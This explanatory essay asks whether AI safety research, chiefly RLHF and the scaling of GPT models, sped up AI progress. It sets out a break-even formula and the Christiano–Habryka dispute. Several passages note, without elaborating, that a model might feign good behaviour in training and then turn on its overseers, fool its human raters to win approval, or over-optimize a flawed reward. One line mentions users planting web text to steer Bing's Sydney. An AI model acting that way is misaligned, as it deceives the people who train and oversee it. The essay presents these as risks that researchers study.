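# AI safety work that may have made things worse: the main cases and how to judge them

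## What it means for safety work to have a negative net effect

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to reduce the harm advanced AI systems could do, including escaping human control or causing human extinction. Much of the field concerns possible future systems: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would do that work far better than any person. Safety work, in the broad sense, is anything people do with the stated aim of reducing this harm, including technical research, public advocacy, grant-making and founding institutions.

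Some AI safety work may have brought the dangers of AI closer. Safety researchers helped develop training methods that also improved AI products, argued for building larger models so that they could study them, and founded companies that now compete to build AGI. Richard Ngo, who used to work at two of these companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers working in the name of safety played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. Others in the field accept much of this history but reject the conclusion that the work did more harm than good. Understanding their disagreement requires a few definitions.

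An action's *net effect* is all the good and harm it causes, compared with what would have happened without it (the *counterfactual*). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim about a net effect rests partly on a guess. The *sign* of a net effect is positive if the good outweighs the harm and negative if the harm outweighs the good, so a project can do real good and still have a negative net effect.

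*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and *alignment* is whether they do what people want. The two are hard to separate in practice. An assistant that ignores instructions is badly aligned and also hard to sell, so a researcher who fixes the fault also improves the product. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, argued in the discussion beneath Ngo's post that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, and that progress on them will almost inevitably speed up commercialization. Safety work has a *capabilities externality* when it makes AI systems more capable or more profitable as a side effect. People fear that this will cause *acceleration*, meaning that AI reaches a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would and everyone has less time to prepare.

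### Differential progress

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that it was hard to see how to work on AI risk except by doing more AI research, which might cause the disaster. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answered that some of the work was political or strategic, and that the field as a whole had aimed for years at *differential progress*. That means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so that safety is further along when dangerous systems arrive.

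The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has too many independent powers for a ban to hold everywhere, and with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and possibly over their order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, research on vaccines and diagnostics should stay ahead of biological weapons.

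Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. He sees no strong reason why long-range sea voyages had to come before vaccines or antibiotics, and if the medicines had come first, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and other funders, who should adjust the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of cases where one reduces the risks of another.

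The principle of differential progress fits AI awkwardly because a single piece of research often improves both a model's safety and its capabilities, whereas a vaccine and a virus are separate things. The principle allows such research if it advances safety more than capabilities, but applying that test requires comparing the two gains. One reader of Ngo's post argued that a unit of safety research would be worth having even if it always came with a unit of capabilities research, since that ratio would be better than the present one. Another replied that nobody knows how much research makes up a unit of either, which seems right. The comparison needs a common measure, and the obvious candidate is the probability of catastrophe.

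### A break-even formula

Suppose a piece of safety work does two things. It lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, and it brings dangerous AI closer. Then

*net benefit = a − c·m*

where *a* is the cut in catastrophe risk from the work itself, in percentage points, *m* is the number of months of acceleration the work causes, and *c* is the risk added by each lost month. The work breaks even when *m* equals *a* divided by *c*.

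If *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, work that speeds things up by one month has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 percentage points, and work that speeds things up by three months has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The research is equally good in both cases, but the net benefit falls to zero at two months and is negative beyond that. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table keeps *a* at 0.2 and varies *c*.

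| Risk added per lost month (*c*) | Net benefit, one month of acceleration | Net benefit, three months | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.4 months |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 2 months |
| 0.02 | +0.18 | +0.14 | 10 months |
| 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | none |
| −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.35 | none |

Many people hold the views in the last two rows. Those who think acceleration is harmless set *c* at zero, and those who think it is good set *c* below zero. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, arguing that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it early would help against other threats, such as hostile nanotechnology. On that view, an earlier arrival could lower the total risk of catastrophe. The formula also counts only catastrophe. Many people want AGI soon because they hope it will cure diseases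 and end poverty, and they would count each month of delay as a harm in itself.

People who think *c* is positive don't agree on its size. One reader of Ngo's post asked for somebody to estimate the harm from acceleration with "numbers instead of just vibes". Estimates of the total risk are also unstable. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. If such a change shrinks *a* and *c* in the same proportion, the stakes fall but the break-even point stays the same. The sign of the net effect can change only if one changes more than the other, as would happen for someone who concludes that current methods will be enough and that losing months therefore does almost no harm.

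The value of *m* is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on *replaceability*, meaning whether someone else would have done the same thing anyway, and how soon. If a rival lab would have published the same method six weeks later, the acceleration is at most six weeks, however important the method became. Defenders of safety work rely heavily on this argument. One of them said in the same discussion that the AI safety community as a whole had accelerated AI by 24 to 48 months at most. At *c* = 0.1, 48 months would still add 4.8 percentage points of risk, which is a lot for the field's research to offset.

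One mistake is to apply replaceability only to the harm. A commenter on Ngo's post called this "a kind of accounting fraud" because it discounts the harm that others would have caused anyway but counts the benefits in full, as if nobody else would have produced them. If a competitor would have made the same discovery next month, that might have brought some of the same safety benefit, in which case *a* has to shrink along with *m*.

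The other mistake is to treat the "someone else" as a fixed feature of the world. If three safety-minded teams are each confident that the other two would build a certain system within a month, each will put its own *m* at one month or less, and each may be correct. Yet if all three had held back, the system might have arrived a year later. Ngo argues that something close to this happened, since the likely "someone else" at the leading companies was often another researcher who also cared about alignment. *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply from August 2026, quotes Ngo's phrase for this habit, "jumping down the slippery slope". The example shows that one person's choice can have a small effect even when a policy shared by the whole community would have a large one. It does not show that each team should assign itself the full year.

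### Three baselines and the dispute over "pessimization"

"It made things worse" can answer at least three questions, and people often slide between them.

- Was the work worse than doing nothing?
- Was it worse than the best alternative open to the same people?
- Was it a bad bet, given what they knew at the time?

With the numbers above, a team that cuts risk by 0.2 points and causes one month of acceleration lowers risk by 0.1 points overall compared with doing nothing. If the same team could have done equally useful work with no acceleration, it did 0.1 points worse than its best alternative. Suppose instead that the team had good reason to expect half a month of acceleration but caused three months. Its decision was good, because the expected effect was a 0.15-point reduction in risk, even though the actual effect was a 0.1-point increase.

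Whether safety work counts as having a negative net effect depends heavily on what it is compared with, as a 2026 argument over the word "pessimization" showed. Ngo uses the word for the process by which people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, and applies it to the alignment community. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a reader named Lukas objected that the word naturally means making something worse than if you had never acted. Lukas thought the charge was false by that standard, because if the AI safety community had never existed, alignment would probably be in a worse state at the present level of capability. Lukas compared the charge to accusing the effective altruism movement (which tries to use evidence to do the most good) of harming animals because some of its members chose to work on other problems.

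Another reader, Tom, agreed it was implausible that alignment was worse off than if the community had never existed. But he thought the community had plausibly done worse than it would have with some nearby and obvious strategies, such as refusing to do capabilities work or to join the companies building AGI. Tom also thought that a group loses some claim to trust if it sets out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, mostly advances capabilities, and then explains that it was really putting responsible people in positions of power. Lukas found that a reasonable criticism but still thought "pessimizing" was a confusing name for it. By the end the two largely agreed on the facts, but disagreed about whether the word should mean doing worse than if the community had never existed or worse than if it had chosen an obvious alternative.

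Doing nothing is also a hard baseline to define, since other people would have taken the place of those who did nothing. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a 2025 essay, argues that Ngo compares activist movements with imaginary versions that never make mistakes, and proposes comparing them with a likely replacement instead. For AI safety, it suggests, the replacement would have been a crowd of futurists who were optimistic about AI and barely noticed the risks, and the actual community did much better. Ngo partly conceded the point. He said he has criticized other writers for using perfection as the baseline, and he agreed that people could use the concept of pessimization to demoralize anyone who tries something hard. He also said that if he could not specify its mechanisms more precisely, that should count significantly against the concept.

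The replacement baseline is fairer than a faultless ideal, but it requires guessing what hypothetical people would have done, so generous and harsh critics can each imagine a replacement that supports their view. The exchange establishes a fairly narrow point, that neither Tom nor Lukas defended the claim that the world would be safer if the field had never existed. The dispute is about particular projects and their alternatives.

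Ngo's own main charge is closer to the question about bets. He argues that people reasoned badly, picking whichever counterfactual made what they already wanted to do look good. He does not claim to be confident that acceleration has been bad for the world, because he does not trust anyone, himself included, to work out effects on that scale. Marks replied that the effects still matter. Marks wrote that harm would be a reason to abandon a policy, but that Ngo seemed to assume the benefits were close to zero. In the terms of the formula, Ngo had made a case about *m* and left *a* almost unexamined.

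Evidence about what people believed at the time can affect this part of the argument. For example, a reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and most pessimistic members, had publicly praised an early paper on training language models with human feedback. Yudkowsky specifically praised the researchers for foreseeing that the method breaks down under too much pressure and for measuring where it does. Ngo called this a surprising datapoint and said it might shift him somewhat towards seeing the work as "a reasonable bet at the time".

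### Calendar dates and capability levels

Two people who agree on the baseline can still disagree about whether safety has advanced because they measure it at different points. One compares the state of safety research with and without the work as of a given date, and the other compares it as of when AI reaches a given level of capability.

Suppose safety knowledge grows by one unit a month and dangerous AI arrives in month 60, when the total is 60 units. Now suppose a project adds two extra units early on but also brings dangerous AI forward to month 55. On any date after the project, the world has two more units than it would have had, so the project helped if we compare the same dates. But the total is only 57 units when dangerous AI arrives, three fewer than without the project, so it did harm if we compare the same level of AI capability.

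For catastrophe risk, it is usually better to compare outcomes at the same capability level than at the same date, because the danger comes from what the systems can do. When work accelerates AI progress, a comparison by date counts the better models it gives safety researchers as a benefit but ignores that dangerous capabilities also arrive sooner. Comparing by date is still right for harms that accumulate over time, such as deaths from a disease while a cure is pending.

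Measuring by capability level also allows a defence of some acceleration. One reader of Ngo's post argued that a month spent close to dangerous capability is worth more than a month spent far below it, because research and politics both become easier once there are nearly dangerous models to study and point to. If early acceleration uses up an *overhang*, a stock of unused inputs such as computing power that could later allow a sudden jump, then progress through the dangerous stretch might be slower than otherwise. The same reader admitted that the argument weakens if impressive early systems attract more investment in hardware. In the formula, this means that *c* is not a constant, because the harm from losing a month depends on when it is lost, and an action might lose an early month but gain a late one. Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for having no adequate basis to judge the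 net effect of such a trade.

### Other ways to do harm

Safety work can have a negative net effect in ways other than accelerating AI development. It could lead to bad regulation, or to policies that raise the chance of war between great powers, concentrate control of AI in too few hands, or spread it so widely that misuse becomes easy. Activism can polarize the public against its cause. Weak or misleading research can create a false sense of security, and a field that grows quickly can lose the honesty that made it useful. Some possibilities are stranger. A small group of humans seizing power with AI's help might be worse than AI seizing power itself. Efforts to control AI systems might turn them into adversaries, and if those systems have interests that count morally, controlling them could itself be wrong.

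The cases below focus on acceleration. This is the criticism that people in the field make most strongly of its technical work, and it can be checked against papers, products and dates.

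## Human feedback training and the arrival of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people rate as better. Researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released at the end of November 2022. Within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and it later drew many billions of dollars into AI. Critics say that a safety technique made this possible. Defenders say that ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, or that somebody else would soon have used it anyway.

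### How the training works

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent, but predicting text is a different task from following a user's instructions, and GPT-3 was often bad at following them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three further steps and called the result InstructGPT.

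First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and much of the later dispute is about whether OpenAI could have stopped there.

The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that models had given to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer and returns a score *r*. Whenever people preferred answer A to answer B, the training tried to reduce

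*loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))*

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the reward model is in effect giving A a 50% chance of being the preferred answer. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss is only 0.13. If A scores two points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so the training pushes the scores hard in the other direction. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs, which makes ranking a cheap way to collect comparisons.

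In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to score higher. Nobody rates these answers by hand. The danger is that the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well and that people dislike. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

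*objective = r(x, y) − β·log(p(y | x) / q(y | x))*

Here *p* is the probability the model in training gives answer *y*, *q* is the probability the supervised model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses 2.3β points, so its reward must be at least that much higher to make up for the penalty.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

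Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model on people's judgements of how much they would like the consequences of its actions. The main alternatives included trying to write down human values as a formula.

He also expected problems with the simple version. People can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model might behave well throughout training and then turn on its overseers too quickly for them to react. The proposed remedies were *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and *iterated amplification*, in which AI assistants help a person split a hard question into easier parts. Like the simple version, both require a model to learn from slow, expensive human judgements,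 and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that was impractical. RLHF was meant to show that such learning worked, so that people would take an interest in what might go wrong with it.

Sam Marks of Anthropic has defended working on RLHF before debate. Marks argues that if researchers had gone straight to debate, they would have had trouble telling whether a good result came from the debate or from the human labels.

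### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The first big result came in 2017, when Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind used human preferences to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Christiano had considered using computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. An attempt to do the same with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and wanted to eventually work on debate, then built a larger language team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

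In 2020 the team published a follow-up in which a model learned to write summaries that people preferred. Christiano says this work refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some of these safety researchers then started applying it to OpenAI's products themselves. That effort became InstructGPT.

InstructGPT came in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested it mostly on requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's paid service. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang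 and colleagues concluded that, for the moment, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, which was a very useful finding for a company selling a language model.

In 2021 John Schulman and others at OpenAI were building WebGPT, a model that could browse the web before answering. Ngo joined the company that year and recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman called WebGPT alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good one. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and ideas from InstructGPT, and a researcher who was there described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer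 format and the RLHF were already in place, and the team dropped the unreliable browsing.

Other labs were doing similar work. Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's paper presented Sparrow as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents, and according to Ngo it became important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. At Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use a general-purpose language assistant to study alignment, and Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained one with RLHF in 2022. Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers were inventing the assistant in order to have something to align, rather than making an existing kind of product safer.

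### Christiano's defence and Habryka's reply

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, but thought its effect on companies' revenue was still small. He argued that imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would certainly be doing it by then.

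He also thought there was something unwise about trying to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. He argued that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, commented that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3, which had been around for some time, and ChatGPT, which was setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over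 this than writing example conversations did. Habryka said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to commercialization. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, companies focused on capabilities would already be working on it.

Habryka also doubted that anyone else was about to do the same thing. No capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case because competitors had about a year longer to do it first.

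Christiano replied that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in several other ways. The underlying model was much more capable, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, and it was easy to try. People had also failed to notice how good language models were becoming, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He thought a version trained only by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, as someone else who would have built ChatGPT or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives too and might have held off if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

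Ngo sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* and calls Christiano's arguments "very suspect". He objects partly to a lack of candour. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which reported very large effects from RLHF, but his retrospective did not discuss that result, and Ngo says its original version didn't mention ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of the post, but it doesn't settle whether Christiano was wrong about RLHF. There is some evidence on that question.

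### Would supervised training have been enough?

Ngo's main evidence is that a small InstructGPT model beat a model more than a hundred times its size. He quotes OpenAI's announcement and adds in brackets, citing the paper's first figure, that the larger model was a GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, it would badly undermine Christiano's argument, because RLHF would have let a small model beat a far larger one trained with supervised fine-tuning, the method he called nearly as good.

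But Ngo seems to have misread the figure. Its vertical axis shows how often each model beat the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, which Ouyang and colleagues used as a common opponent for all the others. In the caption, though, they say that the small InstructGPT beat "the 175B GPT-3", and they explain in the text that the two differ only in that InstructGPT had been fine-tuned on human data. "The 175B GPT-3" therefore means plain GPT-3, with no supervised fine-tuning. The famous result compares all three steps of training with none of them, so it can't show how much the last two added.

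The rest of the paper reports that contractors liked plain GPT-3 least. A well-written prompt improved it significantly, supervised fine-tuning improved it again, and reinforcement learning gave a further significant gain. Imitation therefore gave OpenAI part of the improvement, using only about 13,000 prompts and less than a tenth of the computing that the full method used. Any well-funded competitor could have afforded that. But the researchers chose which version of the supervised model to keep by its reward model scores, so it also benefited from human comparisons. They also tried fine-tuning GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The results were worse than their own supervised model and about level with a well-prompted GPT-3, so a competitor would have needed to collect good demonstrations of its own.

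Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised a different problem with the InstructGPT result. The training rewarded whatever the contractors liked, and contractors then judged the outcome, so the model may have overfitted to their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by hiring a second group who hadn't produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model probably hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new judges came from the same vendors and may have shared tastes that ordinary users don't. Ngo at first said Barnes's point didn't change much, then conceded in the comments that overfitting could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

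Two models that OpenAI sold to developers allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests on similar tasks that showed a real but modest improvement. This is probably the best evidence for his side, but such tests measure the average quality of answers, whereas a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst ones. One participant in the discussion guessed that RLHF helped only modestly in producing good responses and more in avoiding bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right that RLHF improved benchmark results only modestly, and Habryka could still be right that it mattered commercially.

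In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and soon became notorious for unhinged replies. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, because it differed from ChatGPT in so many ways. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens when a company uses the next best method after RLHF, and described the result as "economically unviable". Ngo also cites Sydney and states as a fact that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, but in the 2023 discussion that claim rested on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and users were planting text online to steer it.

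Defenders of RLHF point out that developers could already use an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT, and it never became as popular. This shows that a good model wasn't enough and that the free, simple chat window mattered a great deal, but not that the window would have been enough without RLHF. If the earlier model was text-davinci-002, ChatGPT changed the training as well as the interface. One user who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 was unimpressed, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer, which may have had nothing to do with RLHF.

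Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has no obvious stake in this argument, and his view supports Habryka's. He said of Sparrow that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He found the raw models not that compelling to talk to and concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing RLHF with raw networks, not with a model carefully trained on good dialogues.

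Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only thing that had changed since GPT-3. Christiano's claim that imitation alone would have had a very similar effect also looks too strong, since RLHF brought a further gain in OpenAI's own tests and avoiding embarrassing replies was important. Without RLHF, ChatGPT would most likely have been somewhat worse and harder to control. It might still have become a sensation, perhaps a little later.

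### What RLHF did for safety

Human feedback training also had benefits. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also learned to follow instructions in languages and on programming tasks that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data, which matters for safety because people will never be able to supervise everything a model does.

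InstructGPT's results on toxicity and bias were less impressive. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause real harm.

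The 2020 summarization paper measured when too much training against a reward model starts to make summaries worse in people's eyes, which its researchers had expected to happen eventually. Researchers call this *over-optimization*. It is a small, harmless version of what many in the field fear from powerful AI, which is that a system will pursue a flawed measure of what people want at the expense of the real thing. At the time, Yudkowsky praised the researchers' foresight as unprecedented, though that doesn't tell us whether he thought developing RLHF was a good idea overall.

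Some critics think RLHF made safety harder because it could hide the signs of poor alignment without fixing it, or teach a model to win approval by fooling its raters. Christiano agrees that some behaviour looks fine but isn't. However, researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the underlying problems, and he thinks developers who lacked it would have used other superficial fixes. He is less certain whether a model trained with RLHF is more dangerous than an equally useful one trained by imitation, but he suspects the difference is small.

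The most damaging point is that RLHF may not have served its original purpose, which was to be the first step towards methods for supervising AI that people can't easily judge. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. Christiano himself said the argument he found most compelling against RLHF's value was that most of the follow-up work didn't function well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other approaches. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. If the early start led to little progress on the harder problem, then the direct cut in risk (*a* in the break-even formula) is smaller than he had hoped.

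### How many months?

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this was far too high. He argued that if Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and every other influence on the industry were given similar credit, the effects would add up to many times the variation there was to explain. He later noticed that this objection was flawed because it added effect sizes when it should have added variances. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have a $10 billion effect, because 100 × 10² = 100².

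The two moved closer once Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5%, and guessed that it might bring AGI forward by a week or two. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected the added investment to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF alone brought AGI forward by at least 4–8 weeks.

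The last column of the table applies the break-even formula with its illustrative value of 0.1 percentage points of added risk per lost month.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Direct cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work on RLHF and early language models | a few days | about 0.01 points |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.02–0.09 points |
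| Habryka, for RLHF's share of ChatGPT (taken as half) | 4–8 weeks | 0.09–0.18 points |
| Habryka, for the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.18–0.37 points |

Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, but he doesn't say by how many months it sped up progress, and his account doesn't include enough information to work that out.

Apart from the "few days" in the first row, which Christiano added to his post much later, these figures are guesses from early 2023, before anybody knew how large the boom would be. One commenter in the same discussion raised their estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half just because of the news that it had 100 million users. The release of GPT-4 allows a rough check. Christiano thought the gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released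 GPT-4, which it did in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about that long at most, which is close to the top of Habryka's range. This check applies only to the decision to release ChatGPT, since OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 as well. It is much harder to estimate how long the industry would have taken to develop RLHF without safety researchers, partly because the people most likely to do it at DeepMind and Anthropic were safety researchers too.

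Measuring the harm in months of acceleration also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft into the race. He thought both were less careful than the existing AI labs and would make regulation harder. Another participant thought regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and because a sudden shock could make the public take AI risk seriously. Christiano also thought it plausible that waking the world up a week earlier was good. He thought the stronger case against safety researchers was their part in training language models in the first place, rather than their work on RLHF.

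## Scaling language models in order to study their safety

The GPT models did not begin as safety work. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's work on the first one, which came out in 2018 and attracted little attention. Much of the push to build far larger ones came from Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and now heads Anthropic, and one of his main reasons was that he thought safety research needed them.

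### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

Human feedback had worked for training simulated robots to do things like backflips, but most of what people care about is harder to show in a simulation. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, who quotes him in *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was much too weak for that. Irving told Sebastian Mallaby, for his DeepMind book *The Infinity Machine*, that the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

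Amodei also had broader reasons for scaling. He told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI should look for systems that posed some of the same difficulties and learn to handle those first. Hao also reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, which would give it a lead over other developers. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

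One reader of Ngo's post argued against the research case. Safety researchers would get to study strong models whenever those models arrived, the reader said, so building them sooner gives researchers no extra time with them and takes away years they could have spent on problems that don't require strong models. Another reader replied that this is fully true only if the world would pause at each level of capability until somebody had solved the problems there.

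Amodei was probably right that some safety research needed larger models, given Christiano's later disappointment with the work that followed RLHF. But that means GPT-3 was too small for much of the research that was supposed to come next.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and withheld the full version until November because it feared misuse. By then the model had helped the company raise money. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment, and Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last person Microsoft's leaders still wanted to convince. In April a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarize documents and answer some questions. It impressed him just enough for the deal to go through.

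Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 of the best chips then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train a single model. At the time, people considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some thought a more gradual approach would be more scientific and predictable. Sutskever backed Amodei, as did OpenAI's leaders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman.

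The result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues reported that it was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI kept the model's parameters private, but it published the paper in May and began selling access in June. Rivals could therefore see what scale had achieved, even if they couldn't copy the model.

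Mallaby names Amodei, Irving and Christiano as supporters of the rapid scaling of GPT-2, which he thinks set off a dangerous race. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported it, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. If Christiano objected privately, people outside the company had no way of knowing, and Ngo thinks they took his involvement as a reason to trust OpenAI's whole approach.

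### The scaling laws paper

Before GPT-3, Amodei's group had studied how much language models improve as they grow. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the results in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's *loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. They then compared loss with the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computing. Each relationship followed a power law. For computing, when divided well between a larger model and longer training, it was roughly

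*loss = (K / C)^0.05*

where *C* is the amount of computing and *K* is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. These are steeply diminishing returns, since each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the last. But they were remarkably regular, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

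A rival could use this to estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. It could also see that it didn't need a brilliant new design, because details such as the network's depth and width mattered little within a wide range. The law predicts loss but not which new abilities a lower loss will bring, and it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. In a 2024 interview quoted by Willison (2024), Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

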